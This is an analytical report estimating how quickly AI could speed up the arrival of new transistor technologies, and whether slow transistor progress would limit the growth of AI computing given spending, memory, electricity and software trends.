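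One to two years is a reasonable estimate for the ramp. Advanced nodes take about a year to reach a commercial yield, compared with three to six months for mature ones, according to Futurum's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*. Rapidus plans to go from 6,000 to about 25,000 wafers a month within its first year of production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027*, while TSMC's N3 was still growing after two years. AI could raise the yield sooner, but the fab would still have to install the rest of its tools.

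The three AI cases change the inputs as follows.

| Case | Changes | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking only | Thinking goes 10 times faster. AI cuts the number of cycles by a factor of 5 (low) or 2 (high), but each qualification still takes at least one round | Assumed, from indirect evidence |
| Thinking and money | Also, full cycles take 6 weeks and short ones 2 weeks. Equipping takes 2 to 4 years and starts with integration | Partly sourced |
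| Thinking, money and robots | Also, equipping takes 1 to 2 years and the ramp 6 to 12 months | Assumed |

In one example of a short cycle, Rapidus put its first batch of wafers into its new fab in June 2025 and had working nanosheet transistors 12 days later, according to Converge Digest. These wafers presumably didn't have all the wiring of a finished chip.

### Which stages can overlap?

Intel organised its work as a pipeline that ran from research to pathfinding, development and manufacturing, according to Chip History Center's *Intel's R&D Pipeline*. While one node was in the factory, others were in earlier stages. This lets a company introduce nodes more often, but it doesn't shorten the time each node takes. Shortening that time requires overlapping the stages of the same project.

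Equipping is the easiest to overlap with other stages. A cautious chipmaker orders its machines when the process works on the pilot line, so equipping runs alongside qualification. One that can afford to buy the wrong machines orders them when integration begins. That gives two rules for the time to a first product:

- No AI, and thinking only: device research + integration + the longer of qualification and equipping.
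- With money: device research + the longer of equipping and (integration + qualification).

The ramp follows the first product. Device research and integration overlap somewhat, but the totals include them as separate stages because engineers can't integrate a transistor until they have mostly settled its design.

### Totals for the four cases

All figures are in years.

| Stage | No AI acceleration | Thinking only | Thinking and money | Thinking, money and robots |
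| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Device research | 3.0–7.0 | 0.5–2.3 | 0.3–1.3 | 0.3–1.3 |
| Integration | 4.8–13.0 | 0.9–5.3 | 0.5–2.8 | 0.5–2.8 |
| Qualification | 1.0–2.0 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Equipping | 3.0–5.0 | 3.0–5.0 | 2.0–4.0 | 1.0–2.0 |
| **First product** | **10.8–25.0** | **4.4–12.6** | **2.3–5.3** | **1.3–4.7** |
| Ramp | 1.0–2.0 | 1.0–2.0 | 1.0–2.0 | 0.5–1.0 |
| **Full output of the first fab** | **11.8–27.0** | **5.4–14.6** | **3.3–7.3** | **1.8–5.7** |

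For example, the high value for integration with thinking only is 5.3 years. Three years of thinking shrink to 3.6 months, and 40 cycles fall to 20, which take 60 months, for a total of 63.6 months.

The range without AI includes the roadmap's 15 to 17 years, but the range is so wide that this is only a weak check on the calculation. The roadmap's dates also include time spent waiting for silicon to stop improving, which the calculation leaves out.

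A low total requires every input to be favourable at once. The 2.3-year total with thinking and money is especially hard to believe, because it allows only about a year from the start of the project to the end of qualification. The rest is spent waiting for equipment, most of which a chipmaker would have to order before it had a working process. Rapidus broke ground in September 2023 and aims for mass production in 2027, so it has allowed more than three years even though it is in a hurry and started from a nanosheet process developed with IBM. Refitting an existing fab could be faster, but it would involve unfamiliar machines for growing and transferring 2D crystals.

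The robot case doesn't include the time to build the robots. If that took five years, the case would have no advantage over ordinary spending.

### Which input matters most?

The baseline for changing one input at a time uses values near the middle of each range: two years of thinking in each of the first two stages, 36 short cycles, 27 full cycles and four years of equipping. Without AI, the first product takes 17.8 years. If AI contributes only thinking, and cycles are cut by a factor of three, it takes 7.7 years.

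| Input changed, with thinking only | Favourable value | Years | Unfavourable value | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor by which AI cuts the cycles | 5 | 6.4 | 2 | 9.3 |
| When the chipmaker orders equipment | Start of integration | 5.2 | End of integration | 7.7 |
| Full cycles needed without AI | 15 | 6.7 | 40 | 8.7 |
| Time to equip a fab | 3 years | 6.7 | 5 years | 8.7 |
| Length of a full cycle | 6 weeks | 6.5 | 4 months | 8.4 |
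| Speed of AI thinking | Infinite | 7.3 | 3 times human speed | 8.6 |
| Short cycles needed without AI | 24 | 7.3 | 48 | 8.0 |

The number of cycles AI can avoid makes the largest difference, nearly three years. If AI avoided none, the total would be 14.2 years even if it thought ten times as fast as humans. Infinitely fast thinking would then save only five more months.

Once chipmakers spend freely, equipping the fab becomes the main delay. With middle values for the thinking-and-money case, the first product takes 3.7 years, including three years to equip the fab. Halving the cycles again saves three months, while equipping the fab a year sooner saves a full year. With robots, slow learning can become the main delay again. In the high total for that case, integration and qualification take 3.4 years and equipment takes two.

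So two people could agree about how intelligent the AI is and still disagree by several years, because one expects chipmakers to order machines early and the other doesn't.

### A silicon CFET and a magnetic switch

The silicon CFET needs much less new work. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes the version made in one continuous process as the least disruptive and the fastest to introduce. A switch that works on another principle, such as the magnetic logic device that Intel first demonstrated at room temperature in 2021, needs the most new work. All the inputs for this switch are assumed, and its qualification takes as long as the 2D transistor's. Equipping takes the same time in every case, but starts earlier when money is available.

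| | Silicon CFET | Magnetic logic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device research: thinking | None left | 5–10 years |
| Device research: short cycles | None left | 60–180 |
| Integration: thinking | 1–2 years | 2–4 years |
| Integration: full cycles | 15–24 | 30–60 |
| Equipping | 2–3 years | 3–10 years |
| **First product, no AI acceleration** | **6.8–11.0 years** | **22.5–54.0 years** |
| **First product, thinking only** | **2.9–6.2 years** | **6.2–26.4 years** |
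| **First product, thinking and money** | **2.0–3.0 years** | **4.0–14.8 years** |

imec's current date for the CFET, about 2033, is near the low end of the range without AI. An earlier version of the roadmap had the CFET arriving in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware, so a further delay wouldn't be surprising.

The range for magnetic logic is so wide because nobody knows how to make it fast enough, or whether that is possible. The formula assumes that the research eventually succeeds. It also leaves out the new circuit designs and software that such a switch might need.

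### How do published estimates compare?

Published estimates generally cover either the whole path without superhuman AI or only the last part with AI. The analyst firm Futurum says in *Applied Materials and TSMC Partner to Drive Semiconductor R&D Roadmap* that new chip materials traditionally take 10 to 15 years to commercialise. This overlaps the lower part of the 11-to-25-year range for 2D transistors. A higher total is reasonable for a new channel because it affects more of the process than most new materials do.

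Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, hopes to roughly halve the 10 to 15 years at its EPIC Center in California. Applied Materials (2023) blames part of the delay on companies working separately and one after another. At the centre, chipmakers can try new machines months or years before they could install them in their own fabs. The centre also aims for faster learning cycles, according to ASU News' *ASU joins Applied Materials' EPIC Center as inaugural university research partner* (2026). In the formula, these changes mean more overlap and a smaller c.

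With a saving of that size, new materials would take 5 to 7.5 years without superhuman AI, which is within the range for the thinking-only case. But the saving is a target from a company that sells the equipment, and the centre is too new to have taken any material through the whole process. If the centre meets the target, AI would have less waiting left to remove.

Forethought estimates a delay of months for bringing new chip technology into fabs, but that estimate doesn't cover a new channel material, so it isn't comparable with these totals. Forethought also estimates that making as many AI chips as already exist would then take about 12 months.

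### From the first product to half of AI compute

Forethought's 12-month figure bears on the last finishing line, when the new transistors supply half the computing power of all AI chips in service. If installed computing power multiplies by g each year, all new chips use the new transistor and no old chips retire, its share after t years is

share = 1 − g^(−t)

With an assumed annual growth factor of g = 2.3, the share passes half after ten months and reaches 57% after one year and 81% after two. The closest published rate is Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's computing stock grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year, which gives 55% after one year. Forethought's 12-month doubling gives exactly half after one year.

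The stock of computing could be growing much more slowly by the time a new transistor arrives. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to push back the date when one company has a trillion dollars' worth of computing from about 2030 to about 2035. Starting from $15 billion in 2025, the company's stock would grow by an average of only about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, the new transistor would take 1.7 years to reach half of the stock.

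Chipmakers also wouldn't switch all their production in one day. Suppose the new transistor's share of newly added computing power rises steadily from zero to 100% over R years. Until then, its share of all installed computing power is

share = [t − (1 − g^(−t)) / ln g] / R

With R = 3, it takes about 2.6 years to reach half if g = 2.3, and a little over three years if g = 1.5. In the middle version of the thinking-and-money case, the first product arrives after 3.7 years, so half of AI compute would run on 2D transistors after about six or seven years. That requires several fabs to convert within three years of the first product.

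## Would a slow change of transistor hold back AI?

A slow change of transistor would probably hold AI back only a little over the next five to ten years. Better transistors add perhaps 10 to 20% a year to AI chips' performance, while the combined computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5 times a year. Most of that growth comes from more chips and better chip designs. The transistor will matter more once companies can't get the money or electricity for more chips. Silicon may be close to its efficiency limit by the late 2030s.

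### How fast AI computing grows

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. In 2023 they grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT.

Growth in AI computing depends on how much buyers spend and how much computing each dollar buys. In data from Epoch AI, spending on AI chips rose from about $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, after inflation, or about 1.8 times a year. Performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, with a range of 36 to 66%. Together, these increase the amount of computing bought by about 2.6 times a year, with spending contributing somewhat more than performance per dollar.

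The largest AI systems also grew mainly by adding chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes most of the growth in computing used for training since 2010 to larger machines. Epoch AI found that each year the leading machines' performance grew 2.5-fold, while their power use and hardware cost doubled.

### How much is due to the transistor?

Nvidia slides on the National Academies website break down a 5,000-fold gain in the speed of a single chip over 12 years. The component gains multiply, so they are easiest to compare in doublings.

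| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 5.0 | 41% |
| Instructions that do many operations at once | 12.5 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Better manufacturing process, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3 | 1.6 | 13% |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | 1.0 | 8% |
| Larger chips | 2 | 1.0 | 8% |
| Total | 4,800 | 12.2 | 100% |

A factor of three in 12 years is about 10% a year. NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) gives the same yearly rate for an earlier ten-year period, in which the manufacturing process contributed a factor of 2.5 to a 1,000-fold gain. TSMC's newest node, N2, is roughly in line with this. SemiAnalysis reports that it uses 30% less power at the same speed, which allows about 1.4 times as much computing per watt, or 13% a year over three years.

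Nvidia designs chips but doesn't manufacture them, so it has a reason to credit design. Liu and Wong, in *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU*, argue that transistor technology made the other improvements possible. They were TSMC's chairman and chief scientist when they wrote it, so they had a reason to credit manufacturing. They point out that moving from 7 nm to 4 nm let Nvidia fit 50% more transistors into about the same area, and special instructions need those extra transistors.

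A broader calculation that includes density gives a gain of at most 2.9 times from 12-nm to 3-nm transistors for typical AI work. Those processes entered production about six years apart, so this is at most about 20% a year.

Suppose transistors stopped improving today and everything else continued at its recent pace. If better transistors contribute 10% a year, AI computing would grow about 2.3 times a year instead of 2.5. After five years, it would be seven months behind where it would otherwise have been, or 15 months behind if better transistors contribute 20% a year. Silicon will keep improving, so a late successor should cause a shorter delay than that.

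But some of the other gains can't continue for long. Designers can halve a 4-bit number only twice before reaching a single bit, and lithography machines can't print a chip much larger than today's biggest. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that performance grew 36% a year when the numbers stayed at 16 bits. As the one-off gains run out, the transistor's share of the remaining progress will probably rise.

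### Packaging, memory and software

Packaging gets around the limit on chip size by joining several chips on a larger piece of silicon. Liu and Wong describe a TSMC method that fits up to six full-size chips' worth of processors beside a dozen stacks of memory. In 2024 they forecast that such packages would hold more than a trillion transistors within a decade, ten times as many as a typical AI chip had at the time.

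Faster memory can help even when the processor doesn't change. Nvidia's H200 uses the same processor as the H100 but has more and faster memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing VC, reports that this made one language model run up to 1.9 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that memory capacity and speed had doubled every four years, much more slowly than arithmetic speed.

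AI agents need particularly large amounts of memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that a shortage of memory capacity can leave both the processor and the memory connection partly idle, and that links between chips are the next limit. Memory capacity and links between chips have both improved. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for arithmetic alone.

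Packaging and memory can also limit how many AI chips manufacturers make. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, they, not the supply of processors, were the bottleneck in 2025. A better processor transistor would not have removed that bottleneck.

Software has improved faster than any part of the hardware. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that the number of AI models a fixed set of chips can run has more than tripled each year for five years. By Nvidia's figures, better manufacturing processes took 12 years to produce a threefold gain.

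| Source of more useful computing | Growth per year | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More chips | 1.8 times | Spending, early 2024 to late 2025 |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | 1.3 times | Nvidia chips over 12 years |
| Specialised circuits | 1.2 times | Nvidia chips over 12 years |
| Stacking and packaging | 1.3 times | TSMC's forecast of transistors per package |
| Memory capacity and speed | 1.2 times | Chips released up to 2023 |
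| Software | Over 3 times | Models per chip over five years |
| Better transistors | 1.1 to 1.2 times | Nvidia's breakdown and the broader calculation |

The rows overlap, so multiplying them would count some gains twice. For example, packaging makes room for both more transistors and more memory.

### Epoch AI's slowdown forecast

Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of slower growth in AI computing depends on how investors behave as well as on lead times. Investors don't know whether a thousandfold expansion would be profitable, so they will probably expand about tenfold, see what the new models earn, and then decide on the next step. Each tenfold step adds about a year to the lead time.

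Epoch AI expects this to delay a trillion-dollar stock of computing from about 2030 to about 2035. The delays accumulate from round to round, which is why the expected delay is five years even though going from OpenAI's $15 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold steps. In a simple version of the calculation, the company grows 2.2-fold in each round, which is 0.34 of a tenfold step (log₁₀ 2.2 ≈ 0.34), so each round takes 0.34 years longer than the one before. Five rounds that would have taken a year each take 1.34, 1.68, 2.03, 2.37 and 2.71 years, or about ten years in total.

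The calculated delay depends heavily on the estimate that lead times grow by one year per tenfold increase. That is Epoch AI's main estimate elsewhere, but it also cautions that they might grow by only 4 months instead of 8. In the simple calculation, the delay is 3.4 years with 8 months and 1.7 years with 4.

Epoch AI also notes that builders can sometimes go much faster. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, which typically takes one to two years. Better tests of a model's economic value could let investors commit money before they see its revenue, and companies can apply for permits before they have funding. The forecast covers a company's whole stock of computing, so the largest training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of their chips.

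The leading companies showed no clear slowdown by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI had also based its 2.2-fold rate on OpenAI's spending, so growth has been faster than even its forecast that assumed no delays. But the new rates may be averages over several years, which could hide a recent slowdown.

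Construction has also kept up. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

The slowdown may still come later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The leading AI companies don't use most of the world's AI chips, so for now they can grow faster than chip production by taking a larger share, but they can't do that indefinitely. Money is also getting tighter. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five large technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Chipmakers also face a wait of about two years for EUV machines ordered now.

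### Forethought's three scenarios

Forethought thinks AI could improve enormously through software before hardware has to change. It measures this progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

Forethought estimates that software efficiency could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. It assumes that training the first AI as capable as top human experts would take 10²⁹ operations, while a human learns with about 10²⁴. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore provide five of those orders. The other seven would come from learning more efficiently than the brain, which Forethought says is very uncertain.

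Chip production could add about five orders of magnitude using energy available on Earth, and another nine if solar power in space captured all the Sun's output. A new channel material that made chips two or three times as efficient would add less than half an order of magnitude.

The production estimate depends on a vast supply of energy. AI computing already uses tens of gigawatts. At today's efficiency, 100,000 times as much computing would need thousands of terawatts, over a hundred times humanity's total power use today.

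Forethought describes three plausible ways for the gains to arrive.

| Scenario | Software | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradual | AI research alone doesn't make progress accelerate | Growth starts at about the pace of 2020–2024, then speeds up as AI and robots improve and build chips |
| Bumpy | Software improves rapidly by about 3 orders of magnitude, then slows | Hardware gains start slowly after the software burst |
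| Rapid | Software improves by 6 or more orders of magnitude within months | Better AI shortens the hardware delays, so there is no noticeable pause |

Hardware matters most in the gradual scenario and during the pause in the bumpy one. Even then, companies would probably first build more silicon chips, since that doesn't require a new manufacturing process. In the rapid scenario, AI would become far more capable than people while running on silicon, and then work on the next transistor.

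The likely scenario depends partly on how much software improves when research effort doubles. Forethought's estimate is 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Call this number r. If the number of chips stays fixed and better software provides proportionally more AI researchers, a simple model gives:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the previous one, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.4, each takes 2.8 times as long, and progress soon stalls. Forethought's range includes both outcomes, so it puts the chance of acceleration from software alone at only about 50%.

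### Does software research need more chips?

Automated AI researchers would have to share chips for their experiments, as Aschenbrenner acknowledges, so software progress might stay slow if the number of chips didn't grow. People disagree about how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose AI increases the amount of thinking 1,000-fold while computing stays the same. If the rate of progress is proportional to √(thinking × computing), research goes about 32 times faster. If every advance needs a fixed amount of computing and the chips are already busy, research doesn't speed up at all.

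80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, that automated research would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one year, and possibly ten years. Forethought's figure of 1.2 is for thinking alone, so it supports the view that thinking can produce much of the progress. But AI companies have added researchers and computers at the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused past progress.

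Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate in 2025 how easily thinking can substitute for computing in AI research, using data from several AI companies. It substituted easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

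Epoch AI reports that computing is the largest cost at AI companies. This suggests that computing is valuable but doesn't prove it, because the companies also need chips to serve customers. In 2025, Epoch AI expected the rapid growth in training models to reason to soon run into limits on computing. Such training would then be an example of a new software method that gives quick gains until it needs more chips.

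More recent evidence doesn't settle the question. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. That figure measures how much the researchers use AI, not how much they discover with it, and the agents also use chips. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Nobody has yet observed the case in dispute, which is research with fully automated staff and a fixed number of chips.

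Even if software research needs more computing, it doesn't necessarily need a new transistor. Companies can run more experiments by using more silicon chips, which they are buying quickly.

### When the transistor becomes the limit

AI's electricity use will probably make the transistor important before silicon reaches its physical limits. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the recent improvement in efficiency at a factor of 1.4 a year. If that continues and computing grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, power use will grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Starting from 30 gigawatts in 2026, AI would use as much electricity as the whole world does today by about 2034. Growth in computing will have to slow before then, unless efficiency improves much faster.

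Once the electricity supply stops growing, computing can grow only as fast as chips become more efficient, recently about 40% a year. A transistor that made chips two or three times as efficient would then be worth two to three years of progress. A limit on spending would have a similar effect, because companies could get more computing only through better performance per dollar.

A shortage of memory would slow AI, but a new transistor in the processor wouldn't help much. 2D transistors might help if manufacturers used them to make denser memory.

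If software gains run out, AI progress will depend more on hardware, though companies could still build more silicon chips while they had the money and power. A new transistor becomes hard to do without once silicon chips stop getting more efficient. Ho and colleagues' typical estimate leaves room for a 200-fold improvement in efficiency over the H100, a chip from 2022. At 40% a year, chips would reach that limit in about 2038, or between 2034 and 2043 using their range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold. Practical limits on voltage and wiring could slow the improvement well before then.

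### What forecasters should assume

| Forecast to | Transistor | Computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2031 | Silicon, improving by 10 to 20% a year | Yearly additions rise about 7-fold if spending stays flat, or about 100-fold if recent growth continues |
| 2036 | Silicon, unless superhuman AI arrives early and chipmakers spend heavily | Efficiency rises up to 30-fold; electricity and money decide the rest |
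| 2046 | Silicon or a successor, so the forecast should state which | About 50-fold more efficiency from today at most, unless chips use a different kind of switch or circuit |

For a five-year forecast, spending and memory supply matter far more than new channel materials. A new transistor process would take nearly all five years to reach its first product, even with superhuman AI from the start and plenty of money.

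A ten-year forecast should include an explicit assumption about electricity, not just extend today's 2.5-fold growth to 2036. Growth at that rate would require AI to use about three times as much electricity as the world now generates.

Extending the efficiency trend for 20 years gives misleading results. At 40% a year, chips would become more than 800 times as efficient, but ordinary CMOS probably has only about a 50-fold gain left. A new transistor channel wouldn't close that gap, so the forecast would also have to assume something like reversible logic or a switch that works at a much lower voltage.
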